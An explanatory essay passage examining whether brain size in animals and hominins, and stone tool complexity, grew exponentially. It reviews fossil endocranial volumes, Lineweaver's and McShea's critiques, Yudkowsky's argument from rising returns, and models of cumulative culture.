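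The fossil record supports the claim that the largest brains grew enormously, but it doesn't establish how fast they grew or whether the growth was exponential. Hanson lists his figure for brain growth beside the growth rates of the human economy only as a reference, and says it is not directly comparable with them.

### Choosing a trait because it is extreme

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, accepts that our ancestors' brains grew but denies that this is evidence of any general tendency. He was arguing against the astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan, who took the fossil record as a sign that life tends to get smarter, here and on other planets. Their main evidence was a chart by Jerison of relative brain size in vertebrates over the past 200 million years, in which the line leading to humans rises to the top.

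Lineweaver objects to how Jerison chose what to plot. Every species has some feature that sets it apart from its relatives, and ours is a high EQ. Plotting any feature that is extreme in a species today across that species' ancestors will almost certainly produce a rising line, because the ancestors were more ordinary.

He illustrates the point with a "nasalization quotient", nose length divided by body length, plotted for elephants, their relatives and their ancestors. It rises over time and peaks in living elephants, so an elephant interested in palaeontology might conclude that evolution tends towards longer noses. His curve is a deliberate caricature based on little data. He adds that the same method would give a falling line for the human olfactory lobes, which are unusually small, yet nobody infers that animals in general are losing their sense of smell.

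Lineweaver says that to see whether brains generally tend to grow, one has to leave out the human line, since its rise is the reason for looking at brains. In Jerison's chart, most of the other groups, including insectivores, prosimians, monkeys and apes, stay at about the same EQ after branching off. He also objects that the chart gives humans and dolphins a line each, while thousands of species of archaic mammals share one. He expects that if every species had its own line, some would go up, some would go down and the vast majority would stay level.

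Three groups in the chart grew larger brains after they separated from our ancestors. The last common ancestor of birds and humans, about 310 million years ago, had an EQ below 0.1, and birds are now at about 0.8. EQ also rose in dolphins, and in the hoofed mammals and carnivores. Lineweaver replies that these rises were not fully independent. Their ancestors and ours shared more than three billion years of evolution, so they inherited the same genetic machinery for building heads and brains, and the same limited set of ways to change them. This is a good reply to Sagan, because life on another planet would not have had that shared history. It is a weaker explanation of what happened on Earth, because shared machinery makes it easy for brains to change size but doesn't explain why they grew in these groups rather than shrank.

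Lineweaver's last argument is that only one species has ever built a radio telescope. He says that if human-like intelligence were so useful, many lineages would have evolved it, yet dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without evolving it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that a trait can appear only once without being improbable, for instance if the environment did not allow it earlier. Lineweaver grants that the first animals with heads could have kept others from evolving heads.

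*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that people are selective in how they define success, as well as in which trait they track. They rank species by technology and control of the environment, which both depend on intelligence. If they ranked species by how long they have lasted, horseshoe crabs, at 450 million years, would be far ahead of humans.

Lineweaver's objection only partly applies to Russell's and Moravec's figures. They track the largest value found in any animal at each date, regardless of lineage, and Tyler's argument depends only on that maximum. The maximum did rise, but a forecast also requires a reason for it to keep rising.

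### A rising maximum without an upward push

The size of the largest brain can rise even if nothing favours larger brains. Suppose a species splits into two, one with a brain twice as large and one with a brain half as large, and every descendant species then splits the same way. After ten steps there are 1,024 species. The largest brain is 1,024 times the size of the ancestor's, the smallest is 1/1,024 of it, and the median is the same size as the ancestor's. A chart of the largest brain would show exponential growth, doubling at each step, even though increases and decreases were equally common.

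The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea named the two possibilities in *Mechanisms of large-scale evolutionary trends* (1994). In a driven trend, lineages are more likely to increase than decrease. In a passive trend they have no such bias, but the range widens, often in only one direction because the group started close to a lower limit. Stephen Jay Gould, in *Full House* (1996), compared this to a drunk staggering at random between a wall and a gutter. The wall stops him on one side, so he always ends up in the gutter. Gould thought the history of life was similar, because life began with the simplest possible organisms, could expand only towards greater complexity, and is still mostly bacteria.

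Under McShea's tests, a trend driven throughout a group should raise the minimum as well as the maximum, and descendants should exceed their ancestors more often than they fall short. The minimum on Russell's scale has not moved, and his value of 1 for the first animals comes from the weights of living ones, collected in 1940. That fits a passive trend, but it doesn't rule out a driven trend in some part of the animal kingdom. A group that started well above the lower limit would provide a better test, because its brains could have shrunk as easily as they grew. *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (Bogonovich, 2011) proposed a quantitative test of a "diffusion hypothesis" for the same question.

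The toy example produces an exponential only because the number of species doubles at every step. If a fixed number of lineages changed at random, the maximum would still rise, but more slowly than an exponential. Mussini similarly argues that the variety of life on Earth grew exponentially, that the range of behaviour and mental ability widened with it, and that this is why the most intelligent animals all appeared late. He expects more of them in future. If he is right, the maximum can keep rising as long as species keep multiplying, but this gives no reason to expect computers to continue the curve, since their progress does not depend on the number of animal species.

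### How many groups grew larger brains

Mussini also supplies the best reply to Lineweaver, by showing how often large brains evolved separately:

- The common ancestors of Old World and New World monkeys had an EQ of about 1, after a correction for shared ancestry. Both branches later produced species above 3, and within the Old World branch, high general intelligence evolved at least three times, in baboons, macaques and apes.
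- The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had an EQ of about 0.47. The ancestor of modern whales reached about 1.4 around 35 million years ago, and after a second burst 15 to 20 million years ago, dolphins reached 4 to 5. In some dolphin lineages, brains grew faster over the past ten million years than they did in the human line.
- *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants, had an EQ of about 0.2. Elephants now have about ten times that.

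In Lineweaver's elephants, brain size therefore increased over time, as nose length did. But Mussini's examples have the same selection problem as Jerison's chart. He picked the animals that people already consider the most intelligent and looked back at their ancestors, which were bound to have smaller brains. His list shows that large brains evolved several times, which is more often than Lineweaver's elephant comparison would suggest, but it can't show how common such increases were among the groups he left out.

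The dolphins also damage Russell's curve. An EQ of 4 is about 160 on his scale, higher than the 136 he gives for *Australopithecus* five million years ago. If dolphins had reached that level by 20 million years ago, as Lineweaver's account implies, the maximum then stayed roughly flat until the first members of our own genus. Russell's smooth climb towards humans depends on leaving them out. (Estimates for dolphins vary a good deal. Lineweaver puts their EQ at about 8.)

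A high EQ doesn't always mean that a brain has grown, either. Mussini's most encephalized elephant is an extinct dwarf from Sicily with an EQ of about 4. Elephants that evolve small bodies on an island can have a high EQ if their brains shrink proportionally less than their bodies.

Surveys of whole groups avoid the selection problem because they include animals that nobody chose for their brains. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) surveyed mammals in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*. They found that, on logarithmic axes, brain size follows a curve that flattens among the largest animals, so Jerison's straight line is the wrong baseline. No single exponent is right, and a straight line makes big species look less encephalized than they are. Measured against the curve, rates of change differed enormously between groups, and relative brain size tended to increase over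 time in only three orders of mammals: primates, rodents and carnivores.

This result partly supports both sides. Lineweaver was right that most groups show no upward trend, and a universal drive towards larger brains would have shown up in far more than three orders. But the trend was not confined to one order, and these three did not start at the lower limit, so Gould's wall cannot explain them. The bursts in whales and elephants are compatible with the result, since a group can gain a great deal in one or two jumps without a steady trend. Primates showed by far the strongest trend, and they make up the last eight entries in Russell's table, so the recent part of his curve is a poor guide to animals in general.

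## Brain size in the human lineage

The last entries in Russell's table are hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees about seven million years ago. Researchers have measured the braincases of nearly 300 fossil hominins, enough to examine the shape of the growth curve within this one branch of the primates.

They measure endocranial volume either by making a cast of the inside of the skull and seeing how much water it displaces, or from a CT scan. Both methods usually involve some reconstruction, and they don't always agree. One skull from Ngawi in Java comes out at 870 ml by the first and 959 ml by the second. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these averages:

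| Species | Approximate age | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million years | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million years | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million years | 959 ml | 15 |
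| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000–40,000 years | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* | late Palaeolithic | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* | today | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Brain volume rose about fourfold between the earliest hominins, at around 350 ml, and late Palaeolithic *Homo sapiens*, or 2.1 doublings in seven million years. Steady exponential growth would mean a doubling every 3.3 million years, but that would fit badly, because volume rose by only about 20% in the first three million years. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-examines 193 fossils and reports that hominin brains stayed below or just above 500 ml until roughly two million years ago, then tripled in the human line.

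Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, fitted an exponential curve to brain sizes from only the last 3.2 million years. The fitted growth rate is 0.416 per million years, a doubling every 1.7 million years, and the curve reaches 1,412 ml today. Extended back to seven million years ago, it gives 77 ml, about a fifth of the cranial capacity of the *Sahelanthropus* skull, so growth must have sped up at some point. Researchers disagree about whether it sped up in steps or continuously.

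### Four results from much the same fossils

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) compiles the largest set of skulls. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) uses species averages.

| Analysis | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
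| Gingerich | 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years | puts skulls in order of age, without sorting them by species or correcting for body size | two phases of growth, each after a long period of little change |
| Miller and colleagues | averages for nine hominin species | compares each brain with the one expected for a primate of that body weight | growth towards larger brains, at an accelerating rate |
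| Püschel and colleagues | 285 skulls from the last seven million years | separates change within species from differences between species, allowing for body weight | growth within species, faster in later ones |
| Tattersall and colleagues | averages and ranges for each species | goes through the record species by species, with no fitted curve | long periods of stasis, with most increases arriving with new species |

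Püschel's and Tattersall's results are nearly opposite, and much of the difference comes from how they divide the fossils into species. On Java, for example, skulls from Sangiran, over a million years old, average 917 ml. Those from Sambungmacan, probably about 500,000 years old, average 986 ml, and those from Ngandong, about 110,000 years old, average 1,148 ml. If all of them are *Homo erectus*, brains grew by 25% within one species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, which Tattersall and colleagues think possible, brains grew by under 8% within *Homo erectus* and the rest of the increase was a jump between species.

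Püschel and colleagues separately estimated how brain size varied with the average age of a species and with how much older or younger each skull was than that average. Within a species, more recent skulls had larger brains. After accounting for body weight, the average age of a species had no clear effect. Later species could still have had bigger brains than earlier ones. In the researchers' account, brains grew over time within each lineage, and new species kept the gain because they also tended to have bigger bodies.

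They built 1,000 versions of the dataset, each time assigning every disputed skull at random to one of the species experts had proposed for it. They also tried merging *Homo ergaster* with *Homo erectus*, and *Homo habilis* with a larger-brained contemporary. None of this changed the result much, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on how a few skulls were labelled. But Tattersall and colleagues believe the record contains more species than anyone has recognised, and reassigning skulls among named species can't test that.

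The researchers' evidence for acceleration is a correlation of 0.74 between how recently a species lived and how fast its brains grew. Without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest, the correlation is 0.9. The model that assumes steady acceleration fits less well than the models that let each species have its own rate, so the acceleration is a tendency with a lot of variation around it. The body weights are also rough. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no weight estimate of their own, so the researchers drew one for each at random from the range for its species, accounting for age and region where there were enough specimens.

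The width of the time bins also matters. Gingerich calculated the rate of change between every pair of dates and compared the rates with the lengths of the intervals. Under steady growth, the rate is the same over any interval. Under stasis, two skulls a million years apart differ no more than two skulls a thousand years apart, so the rate is inversely proportional to the interval. Under random change, differences grow with the square root of the interval, so the rate falls more slowly than under stasis. On a log-log plot of rate against interval, the slope is 0 for steady growth, −0.5 for random change and −1 for stasis.

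When Gingerich kept every date separate, the slope was −0.71, between the values expected for random change and stasis. He then grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, roughly the error in their dates, and smoothed the averages. This produced four phases, with stasis from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, stasis until about 700,000, and growth until 10,000 years ago. With bins of 50,000 years, he could no longer tell the growth phases from random change. With bins of 200,000 years, the growth phases remained, but the stasis phases looked like random change. Averaging removes short-term ups and downs, so wider bins make any record look more like a trend. The turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago appeared under most of his choices, so they are more credible than the labels for the phases between them.

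Judging by the species averages, those phases don't show acceleration, since brains grew by a larger percentage in the first phase and in less time. They grew from about 500 ml to a little over 800 ml in the half million years of the first phase, and from about 1,000 ml to 1,500 ml in the 700,000 years of the second.

Miller and colleagues do find acceleration, and body size explains much of the difference. They estimated how brain volume depends on body weight in other primates, allowing for shared ancestry, and used this to predict the brain volume of a primate as heavy as each hominin.

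| Species | Actual volume | Predicted volume | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 464 ml | 295 ml | 1.57 |
| *Homo erectus* | 969 ml | 438 ml | 2.21 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1,478 ml | 438 ml | 3.38 |

Between the first two species, actual brain volume rose by a factor of 2.1 and the volume predicted from body size rose by a factor of 1.5, so bigger bodies account for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. They account for none of the growth between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, because the dataset lists the same weight, 57 kg, for females of both species.

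Miller and colleagues compared four models using AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Accelerating growth in one direction scored −23.4, acceleration with no preferred direction −21.9, steady growth in one direction −17.6, and random drift −14.6. On the usual conversion, the data support the first model about 18 times as strongly as steady growth, but only twice as strongly as acceleration with no preferred direction. This is fair evidence of acceleration, but it rests on nine species, and the body weights for four of them come from only one or two specimens. None of the four analyses tests a hyperbolic law against an exponential.

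### Small brains in late species

Two species don't fit any of these curves. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago, and two of its skulls held 465 and 560 ml. *Homo floresiensis* stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 years ago. Its brain was 426 ml, smaller than the average for *Australopithecus afarensis* three million years earlier, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) credits *H. floresiensis* with sophisticated tools.

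The Flores brain may have shrunk, since large mammals often evolve smaller bodies on islands. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* compares the size of this change with changes in other primates. Descent from a typical *Homo erectus* is consistent with those changes only if the Flores people weighed about 16 kg. Descent from *Homo habilis*, or from the small-brained hominins found at Dmanisi in Georgia, is consistent with them at weights between 16 and 24 kg. Tattersall and colleagues think it more likely that both late species belonged to lineages that had always had small brains, and they wouldn't place either species in the genus *Homo*.

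Gingerich left both species out of his analysis, which is reasonable when tracing the ancestors of living people. But this selects a lineage by its outcome, which was Lineweaver's objection to Jerison's chart. The range of hominin brain sizes widened while its lower end hardly moved, as McShea would expect of a passive trend. Tattersall and colleagues, however, argue that brains grew independently in at least three lineages: *Homo erectus* in eastern Asia, the Neanderthals in Europe, and the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* in Africa. Three separate increases in such different environments are hard to attribute to chance, and Püschel's finding of growth within species also suggests that the trend was driven rather than passive.

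### Whether brains have shrunk since the Ice Age

Tattersall's averages fall from 1,499 ml in the late Palaeolithic to 1,330 ml today, a decrease of 11%. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* gives a decrease of about 10% over the last 10,000 years. In *When and why did human brains decrease in size?* (2021), Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decrease to about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and concluded there had been no such decrease.

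Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 169 ml gap between Tattersall's averages. Individual brains vary by about 10% around the mean, so an average of 29 skulls should be within about 60 ml of the true value. The choice of skulls is a bigger problem. Gingerich cites two modern collections of brain weights that convert to about 1,225 and 1,244 ml. These are roughly 100 ml below the modern average that Tattersall uses, a difference of more than half the supposed decrease. Part of that difference arises because a brain doesn't completely fill the braincase.

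Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* tests a mathematical model of brain growth against the fossils. The model predicts a recent decrease of only about 20 g and a peak around 180,000 years ago.

If the decrease is real, people did not necessarily become less intelligent. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that *Homo sapiens* began to think in symbols, probably after inventing language, and that this way of thinking gets better results from less brain tissue, so larger brains would have wasted energy. This is a guess, and the dates fit it poorly. They put the change at around 100,000 years ago, but the largest skulls in the series are from the late Palaeolithic, which is much more recent.

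Ancient DNA offers another indirect measure. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in people today. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, published in April 2026, covers 15,836 people from the last ten thousand years. It reports shifts of around one standard deviation in several polygenic scores, including an increase in those for cognitive performance. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* finds a similar rise in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians over nearly 19,000 years, but no change in a set of variants linked to language. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* finds no overall selection on variants associated with dyslexia over the past 15,000 years.

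According to the West Eurasian study, researchers measured the effects of these variants in industrialised societies, and it is unclear how those effects relate to the traits that helped people survive in the past. A variant that predicts a higher test score today may have spread because of some other effect. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, add that such work has mostly covered Europe, so it can't show a trend for humanity as a whole.

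### What volume says about ability

Mahon gives several reasons to doubt that brain volume is a good guide to ability. Gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 g, and an elephant seal's brain weighs about as much as some people's. Crows and their relatives show sophisticated behavior, though their brains weigh only 6 to 15 g. Living people with apparently similar abilities can have brains of very different sizes.

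Comparisons between close relatives give more support for using brain size as a measure of intelligence. Miller and colleagues cite research in which absolute brain volume predicts the cognitive ability of primate species better than measures corrected for body weight. This complicates their own result, because they found the acceleration in the corrected measure. Among humans, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3. That would account for about 9% of the variation in IQ, and some of the correlation may reflect childhood nutrition or disease rather than an effect of size.

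A larger average brain probably meant more ability over the course of hominin evolution, but nobody knows how much more. A tripling of volume might correspond to a small gain in ability or an enormous one, and the shape of the volume curve can't show which.

### Yudkowsky's argument from rising returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks why selection kept favoring larger brains in hominins despite the energy they use. His argument does not assume that intelligence is proportional to brain volume. An adult human's brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could instead go to the immune system or any other organ. If an extra unit of energy improved survival and reproduction more in one organ than in another, selection would shift energy towards the first until an extra unit helped equally in both.

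Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it can do the same work using 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking brings little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light because each unit of electricity produces more of it.

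He thinks better wiring accounts for most of the difference between humans and *Australopithecus*, because the size of an organ can evolve quickly. If enlarging the brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, the change would probably not have taken millions of years. Gingerich's rates support the premise that size can evolve quickly. Gingerich infers from the smoothed record a typical change of only 0.003 standard deviations per generation, but steps of that size would have produced the whole increase since 3.2 million years ago in about 100,000 years if they had all gone in the same direction. Brain size therefore had time to adjust as the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain changed.

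There is less direct evidence for the better wiring. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex, the outer layer involved in complex thought, is about as large as expected for a primate brain of that total size. Mahon describes many types of neuron and circuit that mammals share. Yudkowsky himself says that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. He argues that this is because complex biological machinery has to evolve step by step, and only a few hundred thousand generations have passed since the two lineages split. Wiring could have improved without visibly changing the gross anatomy, but that improvement remains an inference.

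Yudkowsky also argues that improvements to the brain did not have sharply diminishing returns. A new mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and spreading takes 875 generations. Mutations with a smaller advantage are less likely to spread and take longer to do so. If later improvements had given very little advantage, most would have disappeared and brain evolution would have stalled.

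He does not take the upward bend in brain size as proof that improvements became easier to find. Selection for intelligence probably strengthened as hominins did more with their brains, and that could produce the bend even if returns stayed constant. In *New report*, which announced the paper, he also says that the record provides no direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size.

### Cheaper food and stronger rivals

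The weak point of the argument is that brains can also grow because they become cheaper. Let V be brain volume, c the cost of each extra millilitre in lost survival or reproduction, and B(V) the benefit of a brain of volume V. Selection favours more volume until the benefit of the next millilitre equals its cost, or B′(V) = c. If each doubling of the brain brings the same benefit, then B(V) = k ln V, where k measures how valuable thinking is, and the best volume is

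V = k/c

A fourfold increase in V could come from k rising fourfold, from c falling to a quarter, or from k doubling while c halves. Yudkowsky infers that k rose. If c alone fell, the last millilitre of the larger brain would be worth less than that of the smaller one.

Several explanations of brain growth are mainly about c. Mahon describes how meat and marrow, and later cooking, could have given mothers more energy for their unborn and nursing children. On this view, the larger brains of early *Homo* may have been a by-product of a change in mothers' diets. At age four or five, a child's brain uses more than 65% of the body's resting energy. Another hypothesis is that hominins evolved smaller guts, which freed energy for the brain. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation* suggests that better management of resources let bodies grow, and that brains grew along with them.

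Body growth can't explain the later part of the record, because *Homo sapiens* had a brain 50% larger than that of *Homo erectus* at the same body weight. Yudkowsky could similarly reply that extra energy from food could have gone into muscle, immunity or more children, so the fact that so much of it went to the brain suggests that the brain offered a good return. But this shows only that the benefit of more brain tissue fell off slowly as brains grew, not that better wiring raised it.

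Social competition would raise k, which is consistent with the first half of Yudkowsky's conclusion. If people gained mates or allies by outwitting each other, every increase in intelligence would have made the next one more valuable, even with no improvement in wiring. Both Miller's and Püschel's teams think their results fit such a feedback loop, involving social life, culture or language. Tattersall and colleagues disagree. They argue that competition within a species should have produced smooth growth, but they see long periods without growth, so they suspect competition between species instead. Where researchers draw species boundaries therefore affects how they explain the growth in brain size, as well as the shape of the growth curve.

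Yudkowsky draws the fairly modest conclusion from this record that large gains in ability did not require exponentially more hardware, so an AI might make such gains on existing computers. The inference may be weaker if social competition drove the gains, because a slight edge over a rival can bring a large reward, whereas a slight edge on a scientific problem may bring only a slightly better result. Yudkowsky accepts this point for sexual selection and says that, to the extent it happened, people should lower their estimate of the benefit that would carry over to an AI.

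He also accepts that the returns may have levelled off. Narrow birth canals limit the size of a baby's head, but some people have heads well above the average size, so he doubts that our species is at that limit. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history. The growth of farming, cities and science since the Ice Age must therefore have had some other cause.

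## Stone tools and the accumulation of culture

Stone tools go back about 3.3 million years, so they cover much of the same period as the hominin skulls, and they are evidence of what their makers' brains could do. Tools can also improve without any change in brains. If people learn a technique from others, improve it and pass it on, the improvements can add up over generations until nobody could invent the result alone. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. Many animals have culture in the simpler sense of learning habits from each other, but cumulative culture also needs what *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls a "ratchet effect", in which new techniques build on earlier ones.

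### Turning tools into numbers

Toolmakers of every period worked stone in basically the same way, by striking flakes off a core, and they mostly wanted edges for cutting and scraping and points for piercing. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, rely on this similarity to compare tools of very different ages. They describe each way of making a tool with a list of 33 procedural units, which are separate manufacturing steps such as turning the core, heating the stone so that it flakes better, and striking flakes off with a punch. A coder reads a published description of the tools from a site and marks each step as present or absent.

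The score counts distinct techniques, so a hand axe scores no higher for taking fifty blows instead of five. It has a true zero, but it gives turning a core the same weight as using a punch. It also can't exceed 33, which limits how long it could grow exponentially.

Another measure is the length of cutting edge that a toolmaker gets from a kilogram of stone. If the toolmaker strikes flakes half as large in every dimension, each weighs an eighth as much and has half as much edge, so a kilogram yields eight times as many flakes and four times as much edge in total. This can't go on for long, because very small flakes are useful only as parts of a larger tool, such as a row of blades set in a handle.

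### Tools too complex to invent alone

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted steps to find out when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture. The Debrief, a news site, gives their sample as 62 manufacturing sequences from 57 sites. As a baseline, they used techniques that don't require cumulative culture: those of chimpanzees and other primates, and those from experiments in which beginners worked stone or experimenters struck flakes at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results by period:

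| Period | Steps per sequence | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | overlapping and slightly above |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | well above at the top of the range |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Other complex technologies date from the same part of the Ice Age, including hearths, stone blades fixed to handles, and structures built from shaped logs.

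The top of the range rose by one step between the first two periods, then from 7 steps to 18 in 600,000 years, which is a doubling about every 440,000 years. The earlier rise was far slower, so a single exponential can't fit the whole record. Three broad periods are too few to show whether the growth rate kept rising or changed only once.

Jonathan Paige's doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), suggested that hominins relied on cumulative culture much earlier, by about two million years ago. It compared 1,197 assemblages, or groups of tools found together, with primate tools and random flaking, considering both the variety of techniques in an assemblage and the length of each sequence. The date of 600,000 years ago is only the latest that cumulative culture could have begun, because earlier people may have taught each other simple techniques that a beginner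 could also have worked out alone.

### How far the record favours recent tools

Most of the assemblages in Paige and Perreault's dataset are from the last few thousand years, and the latest are from the nineteenth century. If 1% of manufacturing sequences were very complex in every period, a sample of ten from an early period would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of 200 from a later period would have an 87% chance. A measure based on the most complex tool found would then probably show complexity rising when nothing had changed. The dataset also doesn't give the size of each assemblage, and rare techniques are more likely to turn up in a large one.

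Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole rise. A larger sample should also include more of the simplest tools, but the bottom of the range rose from 4 steps to 5. However, archaeologists tend to write about the most advanced tools at a site, such as hand axes, and pay less attention to plain pebble cores. Paige also tried to estimate when technology began to accumulate faster. The best-supported dates fell within the last million years, but he warns that they are sensitive to dating errors and to the surplus of recent sites. The late rise in complexity is probably real, since it is large and other technologies appeared at about the same time, but its exact size and timing are much less certain.

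The oldest tools are probably missing as well. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the dates of known sites to estimate that hominins first made flaked tools between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago, or 3.89 million if the calculation includes the early tools from Lomekwi in Kenya. Wood, hide and fibre rarely survive, so earlier hominins may have had complex skills that left no trace. For recent periods, the score leaves out metalworking. Making a steel axe involves no stone flaking, so it would score as simpler than a hand axe.

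### Technological measures set beside brain volume

In a review published in August 2026, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, set several technological measures beside hominin brain volume. These are the ones for which they report a course over time:

| Measure | Course over roughly the last two million years |
|---|---|
| Cutting edge per unit weight of stone | rises sharply until the Middle Palaeolithic, then shows no significant increase |
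| Manufacturing steps | almost flat until about 600,000 years ago, then rises |
| Width and thickness of blades | fall from the mid-Middle Pleistocene (several hundred thousand years ago) to the Holocene |
| Farthest distance people carried stone | rises about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres |

They write that the technological measures "do not move together". In their view, toolmakers first got better at producing edge, then at building tools from several parts, and then at making the parts smaller. No single measure captures all three. This is a reasonable description of prehistory, but it is a serious problem for fitting one growth law, because growth in cutting edge stopped long ago while growth in the number of manufacturing steps began late. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues,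 2024) reports one regional exception, a later increase in cutting edge in southern Jordan.

The measures that move in one direction are also hard to turn into a curve. The transport distances come from six separate studies in different regions, and most are maxima, which depend on how thoroughly researchers searched for the source of the stone. The distances could also reflect trade as easily as travel. The blade sizes come from 111 assemblages and have rank correlations of −0.38 (width) and −0.44 (thickness) with time period. These correlations are good evidence that blades got smaller, but they can't distinguish a steady trend from a random walk that happened to drift downwards. Ben-Dor and Barkai note that brain volume is still the only series for which anyone has compared the two.

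### Why culture might grow exponentially

Historical counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries can increase exponentially. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (2008), Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues modelled how this could happen and concluded that exponential growth requires existing culture to make people more creative. For example, someone who doesn't know about string and bent wood will probably never think of the bow.

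The simplest equation for this idea is

dx/dt = gx − lx = (g − l)x

where x is the number of cultural elements, g is the rate at which each element leads to a new one, and l is the rate at which people lose each element. If people instead invented things at a constant rate c, whatever they already knew, the equation would be dx/dt = c − lx. Starting with 100 elements, the two equations give these results after 10,000 years:

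| New elements per century | Share lost per century | Elements after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of existing elements | 1% | 739 |
| 3% of existing elements | 2% | 272 |
| 3% of existing elements | 3% | 100 |
| 3% of existing elements | 4% | 37 |
| 3, however many exist | none | 400 |
| 3, however many exist | 2% | 143, levelling off at 150 |

When existing elements generate new ones, culture grows exponentially if gains exceed losses and decays exponentially if losses exceed gains. A small change in the loss rate can turn growth into decay, or the reverse. If the rate of invention is constant, culture grows only linearly, even if nothing is lost. This is why Enquist and colleagues say that passing culture on can't produce exponential growth by itself.

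In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) put more weight on memory, specifically on how accurately people copy each other. The two positions are compatible. In the table, cutting the loss rate from 2% to 1% doubles the net growth rate, from 1% to 2% per century, so accurate copying matters a great deal. But the growth is exponential only because culture feeds back into invention.

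Stronger feedback produces faster growth. If people invent by combining two existing elements, then ten elements offer 45 possible pairs and a hundred offer 4,950. If a fixed share of the pairs leads to something new each century, the yearly gain in x is roughly proportional to x², which makes the growth hyperbolic. *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020) describes a related model that also allows combinations of more than two elements. It produces a "hockey-stick" curve, with little growth for a long time and then a sudden explosion. In such a model, technology can surge late without anyone becoming more intelligent.

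The effort of learning has the opposite effect, because each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* presents a model in which accumulated knowledge makes both learning and invention easier. In this model, complexity rises exponentially at first but still reaches a ceiling, because learning always takes some effort.

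### Stasis, bursts and losses

The Acheulean hand axe, a large stone tool flaked on both faces, is hard to reconcile with steady exponential growth because people made it for more than a million years. Ben-Dor and Barkai date the main period of stasis to between about 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago. A net growth rate of 1% per century over those 800,000 years would have multiplied the number of cultural elements by more than 10³⁴. Doubling it would have taken a net rate of less than 0.01% per century. If g and l were constant, they must have been almost exactly equal, and the equation gives no reason why they should be. Constant invention with losses explains the stasis more easily, because it levels off without the rates having to match.

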